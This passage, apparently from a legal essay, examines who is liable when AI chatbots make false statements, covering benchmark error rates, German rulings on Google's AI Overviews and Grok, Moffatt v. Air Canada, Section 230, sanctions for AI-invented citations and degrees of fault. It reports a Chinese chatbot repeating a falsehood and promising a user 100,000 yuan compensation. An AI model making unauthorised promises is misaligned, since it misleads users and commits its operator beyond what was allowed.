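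Suppose the rival clinic prints "All our surgeons are licensed" beside a photograph of the surgeon's clinic. Her expert shows the advertisement to 300 prospective patients and a version without the photograph to another 300. If 40 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second think the advertisement says that her clinic uses unlicensed surgeons, the expert subtracts the second figure from the first and attributes the remaining 25 percent to the photograph. Courts have often accepted net figures of around 15 or 20 percent. Testers could use the same method to find out what users understand when a chatbot says that a surgeon "may have" lost her licence.

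### Asking a chatbot twice

The logic of section 1623(c) can also be used to test chatbots, although they take no oath. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 times whether the surgeon held a licence on 1 June 2019, and it answers yes 70 times and no 30 times. At least 30 of those answers are false, whatever the truth is. The tester can establish this minimum without opening the register, so the method is useful when records are missing or expensive to check.

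*Porter* is a good guide to designing such a test. The questions have to match exactly, including the date, because a surgeon can be licensed in March and suspended in June. The tester should also record what the chatbot found online each time, because an answer that changed when the register changed does not contradict the earlier one.

The method can't help the surgeon much in court. She needs to prove that the damaging answer is false, and the contradiction shows only that one of the answers must be. The method also misses any error that the chatbot repeats every time. A developer who trained a model only to be consistent could end up with one that says the surgeon lost her licence in all 100 answers.

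### What an error rate proves

Developers and researchers usually measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *Commit or Abstain*, Demir (2026) tested how models answer when the correct option isn't available. Each of the 5,314 questions shows a passage in which an American court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model must pick the missing holding from five candidates. In a second version, Demir added the option "none of these" to every question and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

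The best of the six text-generating models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right on 88 percent of the original questions. When no listed holding was correct, it still picked one 38 percent of the time. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, did so 86 percent of the time. These were mostly small, cheap models using little or no reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But they show how much an error rate depends on the questions. A court that heard only the 88 percent figure would badly misjudge how the model behaves when it should admit that it doesn't know. A more cautious model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30 percent of the unanswerable questions, but it also chose "none of these" in 26 percent of the answerable ones.

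A low error rate doesn't settle whether a particular statement is false. A chatbot that answers 10 million factual questions a day with 99 percent accuracy still gives 100,000 false answers a day. Suppose 1,000 of those questions each ask whether a different surgeon has lost their licence. The chatbot correctly identifies the ten who have, but wrongly says that ten others have too. With ten errors in 1,000 answers, it is also 99 percent accurate on these questions, but half of its 20 accusations are false.

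A surgeon can't prove that a chatbot's accusation against her is false by showing a court only that the chatbot has a 1 percent error rate. The company can't rely on the chatbot's 99 percent accuracy either, because the chatbot is right only half the time when it makes accusations like this one. If those figures were the only evidence, whoever had the burden of proof would lose. Courts are also reluctant to decide cases on statistics alone and would want evidence about this surgeon.

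A single false answer is weak evidence of how often a chatbot errs. At 10 million answers a day, even a chatbot that errs once in 10,000 answers would produce 1,000 false ones, so a critic could find a damning screenshot of it as easily as of one that errs once in 100. A tester could tell the two apart by checking 1,000 randomly chosen answers from each against reliable records. The worse chatbot would make about ten errors and the better one usually none. This kind of evidence suits a regulator who wants to know whether a company had grounds to advertise its chatbot as 99 percent accurate.

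### Logs as substantiation

Under advertising law, an advertiser must have evidence for a claim before making it. This rule doesn't cover a chatbot's ordinary answers to patients, but a legislature or a developer could borrow it. An operator's log of what the chatbot looked up before answering could then serve as the evidence.

If the log records that the chatbot opened the medical register and the register listed the licence as revoked, the answer had a reasonable basis, even if the register was wrong. Without a search, the chatbot had no comparable basis for accusing a little-known surgeon, even if she had lost her licence. A search the chatbot runs afterwards to find a supporting link would not count, just as the FTC does not let advertisers create evidence after making a claim. The FTC factors also help decide when a search is necessary. Checking a public register takes almost no effort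 and a false accusation can end a career, so a standard of this kind should require the check here, but perhaps not for a question about an old film.

The FTC requires advertisers to have evidence and to rely on it, but a log shows only that a page was available to the model, not that the answer came from it. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. A reviewer therefore has to compare the answer with the pages, including those that contradict it. Otherwise a chatbot could find three reports about the surgeon, repeat the one that says she lost her licence, and pass the check, as the juice company hoped to do with its 19 patients.

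## Whose statement a machine's output is

Attribution is the legal step that makes a machine's output some person's or company's statement. A court needs this step because it can only order a person or a company to pay, correct the record or stop. If a chatbot writes that a surgeon has lost her licence, a log can show which pages the chatbot opened beforehand, but not whose statement the sentence is.

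### The candidates

Suppose a website comparing hospitals runs the chatbot. The website rents a language model from its developer and adds its own instructions about tone and subject matter. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, divide the people involved into those who wrote the web pages the model learned from, the developer, the company that offers the model to the public, and the users. The European Union's AI Act calls both the developer and the company that puts the system on the market a "provider".

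The developer has the most control over how the model answers. It trained the model and it alone can retrain it, so a judgment against the developer could lead to a correction on every website that uses the model. But the developer never saw the patient's question, and the website may have instructed the model to sound certain.

The deployer, here the website, offered the patient the chatbot under its own name and earns money from her visit. It can connect the chatbot to the medical register, add a filter or switch the chatbot off. A small deployer may not know why the model produced the sentence, but it chose to use a model it couldn't inspect.

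Blaming the user for a chatbot's false answer makes little sense when, for example, a patient has asked a sincere question, because she has asserted nothing. Blame is more reasonable if the user dictated a false accusation or posted it afterwards. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in 2025 over false accusations in its models' output, a company spokesman said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading.

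The remaining possibility is that the sentence is nobody's statement. No person chose or believed the words, so on this view they are more like a malfunction than an accusation. The surgeon would then have no one to sue for her ruined reputation. Calling the chatbot the speaker would not help her, because it has no money and no court can summon it.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German online bookshop together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The results included an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from web pages. It began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It included claims that the shop lured customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying, demanded payment from people who had already paid, and changed its name to cover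 its tracks. It also included advice for readers on what to do. A second search six days later produced a similar answer, with a new claim about bills for phone calls that never took place.

The shop belongs to a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints, and its subsidiary GeraMond publishes books and magazines on technology and history. Google's summary confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about those companies, did not mention the publishers.

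The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the company with the dubious one, but Google did not give the publishers a binding promise to stop.

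On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted in case 26 O 869/26. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the prohibited claims. The case depended on the distinction in German law between direct and indirect interferers, which Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains. A direct interferer has caused the harm itself, while a search engine that lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer and is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer because the overview automatically displayed information from third parties.

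The court disagreed. The overview answered the question in its own words and organised the material under headings that none of the source pages used. Above all, it made claims found in none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection to the other companies. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court treated the overview as Google's own content.

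Google relied on two rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court declined to make search engines check pages in advance, partly because people can't navigate the internet without search engines, and partly because a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich judges replied that ordinary links already let people navigate, so AI Overviews may be convenient but are not essential, and that Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anybody. In 2013 the Federal Court had held Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich court distinguished that ruling because autocomplete suggests a question, while an overview supplies an answer. It also denied Google the exemption for hosting companies in the EU's Digital Services Act, because Google had done more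 than host other people's content.

The judges also worried about who else the publishers could have sued, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the invented claims. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, describes an Australian case with the same problem. A newspaper credited a graphic designer for an illustration about a historical child murder case, and Google's AI summary named the designer as the alleged murderer, an accusation the newspaper had not made.

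At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI answers and can check the links. The court applied the press-law rule that a newspaper is responsible for a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

The judgment does not make Google liable for every false overview. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained twice. It also rejected two parts of their claim. The first concerned a statement that they worked with a debt-collection company. The court did not think this was damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The second concerned an allegation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in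 a disreputable way, which neither overview contained. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would not prohibit an opinion that readers form for themselves.

The judges treated the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law usually protects even when it is harsh. It lost that protection mainly because it rested on the false connection to the other companies. But the court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it was nobody's conviction. This is consistent with treating the words as Google's when the publishers want them removed, if responsibility depends on who controls and presents the text, while the special protection for opinions depends on somebody holding them.

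Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way that overviews display web content, according to a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. The appeal judges could agree with the Munich court that the invented connection was Google's own statement, but disagree that the same is true when an overview faithfully summarises a false web page. The Munich court held that Google had adopted even accusations that may have come from customer reviews, such as the one about ignoring written enquiries, by putting them into new words.

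### Grok's post about Campact

A court in Hamburg had reached a similar result eight months earlier with much less reasoning. On 6 August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a political campaigning association, with the note that a high share of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that it doesn't even have tax-privileged status.

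LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop making the claim. xAI had the chance to respond but submitted nothing about whether the claim was true. The court saw no reason to think that users discount a post because an AI wrote it. Grok described its own statements as based on facts, which would lead users to trust them more. The court attributed the statements to xAI in just two sentences, reasoning that xAI ran the account and had adopted the statements by presenting them there.

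This reasoning fits a public post under a company's name, but it less clearly covers a private conversation, where the company presents the answer only to the person who asked. The Munich reasoning depends on who composes the text and controls the system, so it extends more easily to a patient's private chat. Under that reasoning, a court would also have to decide which company has control when a deployer rents its model from another company. Google and xAI each built and ran their own models, so neither court had to decide this.

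Other German courts have reached similar conclusions under competition law. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview at issue was not false. In May 2026, a court in Hamm held a company responsible for its chatbot's answers. Vetrugno notes that the losing side may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal could settle part of the question nationwide.

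### Two chatbots that offered money

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,630 and applied for the reduction. The airline refused, although it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

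Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Treating the chatbot like an employee would not have helped the airline much either, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers.

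The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt still had to prove carelessness. The tribunal easily found that the airline had been careless, because it offered no information about its chatbot and could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

In China, a chatbot went further and promised a user compensation. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort suit over a generative AI 'hallucination'"), report that in June 2025 a man named Liang asked it about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated the claim and, according to City News Service, wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,400). After Liang showed it the university's own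 admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

The court held that the promise bound nobody. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as a company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to announce its intentions and had never indicated that it would honour what the chatbot offered. The court also thought that social and commercial customs do not yet give users good reason to rely on such an offer.

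That left the false information about the campus. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the strict rules for defective products did not apply and Liang had to prove fault. One of its reasons was that the company could not sufficiently foresee or control what the model would write. The court then described three duties. A company must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific alert when major interests are at stake. It must also take the technical measures usual in the industry to improve accuracy, such as having the model retrieve documents before it answers. The company had put up warnings and used retrieval, so the court found no fault. Liang had also produced no evidence that he missed an application or lost money. Neither side appealed.

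Both courts required fault, and much of the difference in outcome comes from what the chatbots were answering questions about. Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could easily have checked what its chatbot said about it, but the developer of a general chatbot can't check in advance what it will say about every university campus. Moffatt also had documents to support his claim.

The contrast between Munich and Hangzhou is also smaller than it looks. The publishers asked the Munich court to stop a statement, which German law allows without proof of fault. A claim for damages would generally require that proof. China's Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on 7 September 2026 that makes fault the default rule for harm involving AI. But Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that a provider may be liable if it is properly notified that its service is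 violating somebody's personality rights and doesn't act promptly. Google had received two notices. Under the guidance, AI is not treated as a responsible actor, and users who deliberately induce harmful output may be liable themselves.

### Statutes against blaming the machine

Two American states have barred defendants from blaming an AI system. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, covers civil claims more generally and bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

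Neither law makes the output the defendant's own statement in every case. The California law preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the blame. If the surgeon sued the hospital website's operator under that law, the operator could not argue that the model acted by itself, but it could still argue that the developer was more to blame. She would also have to prove the other elements of defamation.

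Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law passed in 1996, might protect the website anyway. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why a social network is generally not liable when a user posts a lie about the surgeon. The protection does not cover a company's own content, and under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it.

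On a plain reading, Section 230's protection excludes text that a model composes. The developer's system put together the sentence about the surgeon's licence, and no other person provided it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*.

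Defenders of immunity reply that a model only recombines what others wrote, in response to someone else's prompt. They can cite cases about automated summaries, such as *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a man complained that a Google search preview displayed his name next to words about indecency with a child. The words came from a different case that preceded his in the same document. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because automatically shortening the text did not make Google its author. Defenders also warn that without immunity, companies would make their chatbots refuse harmless questions about real people.

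But the preview in *O'Kroley* contained only words from the page, and the reader could see the gaps. A more useful test, from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another appeals court decision, is whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot that quotes a false news report about the surgeon has contributed little to the falsehood, while one that invents the revoked licence has contributed all of it. Paraphrases are harder to judge, because a model can turn "the board is reviewing her licence" into "the board revoked her licence" by changing a few words.

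Section 230 could also protect the deployer but not the developer. The hospital website might argue that the developer, whose model produced the answer, is the "somebody else" who provided the information. If a court agreed, the developer could be liable and the website would not be, which is nearly the opposite of the result in *Moffatt*. The surgeon would reply that the website's instructions helped to develop the answer, and the strength of that reply would depend on the instructions.

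### Oaths

The answer is simpler under perjury law, which punishes people who lie after swearing to tell the truth. A witness in an American federal court must take an oath or affirmation in a form designed to impress the duty of truthfulness on the witness's conscience. If somebody programmed a chatbot to recite the oath, prosecutors would still have nobody to charge. They could charge only a human who adopted the chatbot's text, either under oath or in a written declaration signed under penalty of perjury, which federal law accepts in place of an oath.

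In 2024, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, submitted an expert declaration under penalty of perjury in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case about Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. He had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited two nonexistent academic articles. Hancock said he had not noticed. The judge accepted that the mistake was unintentional, so it was not perjury, but excluded the declaration because the false citations had destroyed its credibility.

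The oath makes the person who swears it answerable for the statement, regardless of who composed the words. Its weakness is that someone who sincerely trusts the chatbot commits no crime, just as sincerity protected the former patient with her affidavit.

### Signatures and invented citations

Lawyers face a stricter rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a signed document certifies that its legal arguments and factual claims have proper support, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief is not enough if the signer didn't check.

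In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief citing them without reading the cases. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, Schwartz and LoDuca at first stood by them. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but LoDuca's signature made him responsible for research that no person had written.

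Such cases have since become common. A public tracker that Demir cites had counted 2,203 by autumn 2026, more than half of them (1,264) from that year. In 933 cases, a real authority was cited for a point it does not support. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, because a search for the authority's name will find it. The tracker also covers people without lawyers and some judges' orders. Its figures count errors that courts and opponents noticed, so closer checking may explain part of the increase. They do not measure the share of AI-assisted filings that contain errors.

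Appeals courts now respond with fines, orders to pay the other side's costs, and referrals to the bar, which disciplines lawyers. Demir also describes proposals to make the duty more explicit. The State Bar of California wants to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and a Texas proposal would have everyone who signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. China's new guidance requires people who use AI for court filings to verify the citations and disclose that they used AI.

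Signatures work well here because a citation is easy to check and the signer is easy to find. Nobody signs a chatbot's answer to a patient, but a law could require a named company to certify its chatbot in advance. The certificate would have to cover the system's general performance, because no employee could read each answer before it appeared.

### Output as evidence

The accepted view in American hearsay law is that a machine's output is nobody's statement. The rule against hearsay keeps out many statements made outside court, because the other side can't question the person who made them. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court therefore held that a map marker that Google Earth placed automatically from GPS coordinates was not hearsay. Judges still have to consider whether the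 machine is reliable, but the other side can't cross-examine it.

A proposed Rule 707 would fill part of this gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony, the judge would apply the existing test for experts. Among other things, the evidence would have to rest on enough facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

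The rule would not help the surgeon much if she sued over the chatbot's sentence, because she would offer it to show what the chatbot told the patient, not to prove that it was true. The rule would matter if the former patient suing her for malpractice offered an AI system's analysis of the operation to prove that the surgeon made a mistake.

The federal committee on evidence rules released the draft of Rule 707 in August 2025, over the Department of Justice's opposition, and took public comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable, which includes review by the Supreme Court and Congress, it could not take effect before December 2027.

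## Degrees of fault, from intent to strict liability

Once a court has attributed a false statement to a person or company, it usually has to decide how much they were at fault. Lawyers rank fault in five levels. The highest is a purpose to deceive, where the speaker wants the listener to believe something the speaker thinks is false. Next is knowledge that the statement is false, whatever the speaker hopes to achieve. A reckless speaker makes the statement despite being aware of a serious risk that it is false, or without caring whether it is true. A negligent speaker believes the statement, but a reasonable person would have checked it. Under strict liability, the speaker's state of mind makes no difference.

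Suppose the owner of the rival clinic repeats the false claim that the surgeon lost her licence. Only the owner's state of mind changes between the rows of this table. Any other legal requirements, such as an oath or a listener who relied on the claim, are assumed to be met.

| Rung | The owner's state of mind | Laws that apply | Laws that no longer apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose to deceive | Has read the register and wants an investor's money | Wire fraud | |
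| Knowledge | Has read the register, but only wants to sound well informed | Perjury under section 1623 | Wire fraud |
| Recklessness | Has only a chatbot's answer and suspects that the chatbot made it up | Deceit in many courts, most election-lie statutes, and defamation of a public figure (actual malice) | Perjury under section 1623 |
| Negligence | Trusts the chatbot and doesn't open the register | Defamation of a private person in most American states, and negligent misrepresentation | Deceit, and defamation of a public figure |
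| Strict liability | Has checked the register, which wrongly listed the licence as revoked | False advertising in many cases, and English libel unless another defence succeeds | Negligent misrepresentation |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Some American courts, for example, accept reckless indifference to the truth as proof of intent to defraud. The most important boundary is between recklessness and negligence, because under negligence or strict liability a speaker can be liable for a false statement they sincerely believed.

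### An honest but careless prospectus

The English courts drew that boundary in a case about trams. An Act of Parliament allowed a company in Plymouth to run its trams with horses or, if the Board of Trade consented, with steam. In February 1883 the directors published a prospectus saying that the company had "the right to use steam", without mentioning that it needed the Board's consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused its consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

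The Court of Appeal found the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for what they said. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. He thought recklessness was a kind of disbelief, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. An honest belief therefore defeats a claim of fraud, however carelessly the speaker formed it. A good motive does not excuse a speaker who knows the statement is false.

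The trial judge believed the directors' explanations. One director, a barrister named Wilde, knew that consent was required but assumed the Board would give it, because it had seen the plans and raised no objection. Another had understood from the company's solicitors that everything was in order.

Unreasonableness still matters as evidence of fraud. Herschell said that if a belief had no foundation at all, a court might conclude that the speaker never held it. He also said that a speaker who deliberately avoids learning the truth is as fraudulent as one who knows it. An AI developer would risk liability under this rule if it refused to test its model's statements about real people because it feared the results, but not if it never thought of testing them.

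Herschell reached his conclusion reluctantly. He saw a good case for making company promoters liable for careless statements, but thought Parliament should do it openly instead of judges stretching the word "fraud". Parliament did so the next year, in the Directors Liability Act 1890.

### Scienter in American securities law

American courts heard a similar argument about auditors. Leston Nay, the president of a Chicago brokerage firm, persuaded customers to put money into high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist, and kept the money. The fraud came to light in 1968, when he killed himself and left a note. The customers sued the firm's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, accusing them of "inexcusable negligence" but not of dishonesty. Nay let nobody else open his mail, even when he was away, and the customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered this rule and then the fraud.

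The investors in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) lost in the US Supreme Court because they had conceded that they were not alleging intentional fraud. The Court held that investors suing under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act must show scienter, which it defined as a mental state that includes "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The section prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", and the Court read these words as describing something quite different from negligence. It did not decide whether recklessness could be enough. Lower courts have since accepted recklessness, but they usually define it strictly.

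Congress wrote other securities laws to require less fault. Section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, makes a company liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors can avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care. A single section can also contain more than one standard. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the regulator must prove scienter under the first part of section 17(a), which covers schemes to defraud, but not under the other two parts, one of which covers obtaining money through an untrue statement.

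### A statement that might be untrue

The main English fraud offence also applies to some speakers who are unsure whether their statements are true. Section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause a loss or expose somebody to a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the speaker "knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Fraud Act 2006* guidance explains that nobody needs to have gained or lost anything, and that the maximum sentence is ten years. Criminal Defence Barrister's *Fraud by false representation* emphasises that the test is the speaker's actual knowledge, so a person who should have had doubts but had none is not guilty.

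A court would probably require an AI developer to be aware of a risk that the particular statement was untrue, or at least that statements of that kind were. On a literal reading, it would be enough that every developer knows its model sometimes gets things wrong, since any given answer might then be untrue. But the publisher of an encyclopaedia also knows that some of its entries contain mistakes, and nobody thinks that this makes each entry a potential fraud.

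The difference matters for the chatbot that is 99 percent accurate overall but wrong in half of its accusations against surgeons. A manager who has seen only the overall figure has little reason to doubt an accusation, but one who has seen the figure for surgeons surely knows that each accusation "might be" untrue.

Even that manager would probably not be guilty just for releasing the model. English juries judge dishonesty by the standards of ordinary decent people, given what the defendant knew or believed, and a company that openly warns users about its error rate may well meet those standards. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant intended to gain or cause a loss by making the representation, which may be hard because the company earns the same subscription fee whether or not the surgeon kept her licence.

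Prosecutors would have a much better case if the manager hid the test results and advertised the chatbot's information about doctors as "verified". The advertisement is the manager's own statement, the manager knows it is untrue, and its purpose is to sell subscriptions. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the company knew about any single answer.

### Proving intent without a confession

Defendants rarely admit that they meant to deceive, so courts have to infer it from the surrounding facts. Investors suing for fraud in the US must set out a strong case for that inference before they have seen the company's internal documents. In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd* (2007), the US Supreme Court told judges to compare the guilty explanation of the facts with the innocent ones. The suit can continue only if the guilty explanation is cogent and at least as compelling as any other.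 At trial, the investors must show that the guilty explanation is more likely than not.

**Motive** is often considered first. Tellabs argued that its chief executive had no financial reason to mislead anyone. The Court agreed that motive is relevant but said a case need not fail without it. A profit also proves little by itself. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), investors noted that executives of a software company had sold more than 1.5 million shares for about $9.6 million. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said such sales are suspicious only if their size or timing is unusual. The executives who sold in March 1998 received about $21 a share, although the price passed $35 that November. The investors' strongest evidence was that four executives had sold at $30 to $31 in early November, about a month before bad news cut the price from $31 to less than $18 in a day.

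**Access to contrary facts** is often better evidence, but the plaintiff must be specific. The Fifth Circuit would not accept a general claim that internal reports contradicted the company's public statements, and required details of the reports' contents, authors and recipients. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a dated test report showing that the model invents disciplinary records, and a list of the managers who received it.

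When a person fabricates a claim, the fabrication is usually strong evidence that they knew it was false. Nay could not have sincerely believed accounts he had made up. The same inference fails for a language model, because when a chatbot invents a ruling by the medical board, its developer did not make it up and may never learn of it. Courts currently examine the human's mental state. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whether they should examine the model's instead when a person leaves a decision to an AI system.

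**Persistence after a correction** is therefore especially useful evidence against an AI company. In *United States v. Bank of New England NA* (First Circuit, 1987), a customer had, on 31 occasions, handed a teller between two and four cheques and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but did not. On 7 August 1984, it learned that the withdrawals were reportable and under investigation. It still had time to report the most recent one, but it reported none of them until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. The court allowed the jury to treat this later conduct as evidence of the bank's earlier state of mind.

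Once a company receives the surgeon's complaint with an extract from the register, it has reason to doubt the answer. But a repeated falsehood is weaker evidence of intent for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because a newspaper can stop printing the claim, while a developer may try to remove it from a model's answers and fail. Records of what the developer tried would help a court decide whether it made a real effort to correct the error or was indifferent to it.

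### What a company knows

The bank also challenged the trial judge's instruction on how the jury should determine what the bank knew. The judge said that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would make it a criminal merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance because nobody had combined what they knew.

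The case is a weaker precedent for pooling than it first appears. Some employees knew the whole rule, and one teller testified that the head teller once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The judge also did not let the jury combine the partial intent of several employees. The jury had to find that one employee broke the law willfully or that the bank as an organisation was flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. The charge was also failure to report, not making a false statement.

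Later courts have mostly accepted the doctrine but used it sparingly, according to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticises the law for treating knowledge like any other mental state and for applying one doctrine to companies of every size and industry.

The Fifth Circuit refused to pool employees' knowledge in *Southland*. It held that fraud requires a guilty mind in an official who made or approved the statement, or supplied information or wording for it. It would not be enough that one executive made a statement in good faith while another knew it was false. The two decisions can be partly reconciled. Three employees may between them know a whole rule, but their states of mind can't be combined into an intent to deceive if each of them meant no harm.

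Automation makes the *Southland* test much harder to meet. INSpire's press releases had human authors, but no official wrote, approved or read the sentence about the surgeon's licence. Suppose an engineer has test results showing that the model invents disciplinary records, and a clerk has read the surgeon's complaint. A court that pools their knowledge could find that the company knew the sentence was false. But neither of them made the statement, so under *Southland* there may be nobody whose state of mind the court can examine. Pooling also wouldn't show that the company knew the first answer about her was false, because nobody there knew anything about her licence before she complained.

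*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) suggests treating some of the information a company can get from its computer systems as the company's own knowledge. Each proposition gets a score, based partly on how readily the company could have obtained the information, and the company is treated as knowing the proposition if the score passes a threshold. This would cover an error that a quick automated check of the medical register would have revealed. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a low one would treat a company that only should have known something as if it did know. The score also measures only knowledge, while fraud usually requires some intention about what the listener will believe or do.

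A more promising approach appears in a footnote in *Southland*, which quotes an earlier New York decision suggesting that a company might be liable if its management recklessly failed to set up a procedure for giving the market correct information. Managers at an AI company do decide what to test and whether to connect the model to the medical register. If they know that half of its accusations are false and release it anyway, that decision could count as recklessness about thousands of sentences they never read.

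English law may be moving in this direction. *Derry v Peek* is awkward to apply here, because Herschell said that only an honest belief prevents a false statement from being fraudulent, and nobody at the company has any belief about the sentence. Taken literally, his rule would make every automated falsehood a fraud, but he was describing people who assert something while aware that they don't know whether it is true.

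Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that a developer or user could be liable in deceit only if two conditions are met. They must have intended the false output or been reckless about its truth, and they must have intended somebody to believe it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that they would need enough knowledge of the "parameters" of the representation. This seems to allow liability without knowledge of the exact words. Liability would clearly extend to a clinic that instructs its chatbot to tell patients that rival surgeons have lost their licences. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can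 make a statement on a legal person's behalf.

### A duty of care in place of intent

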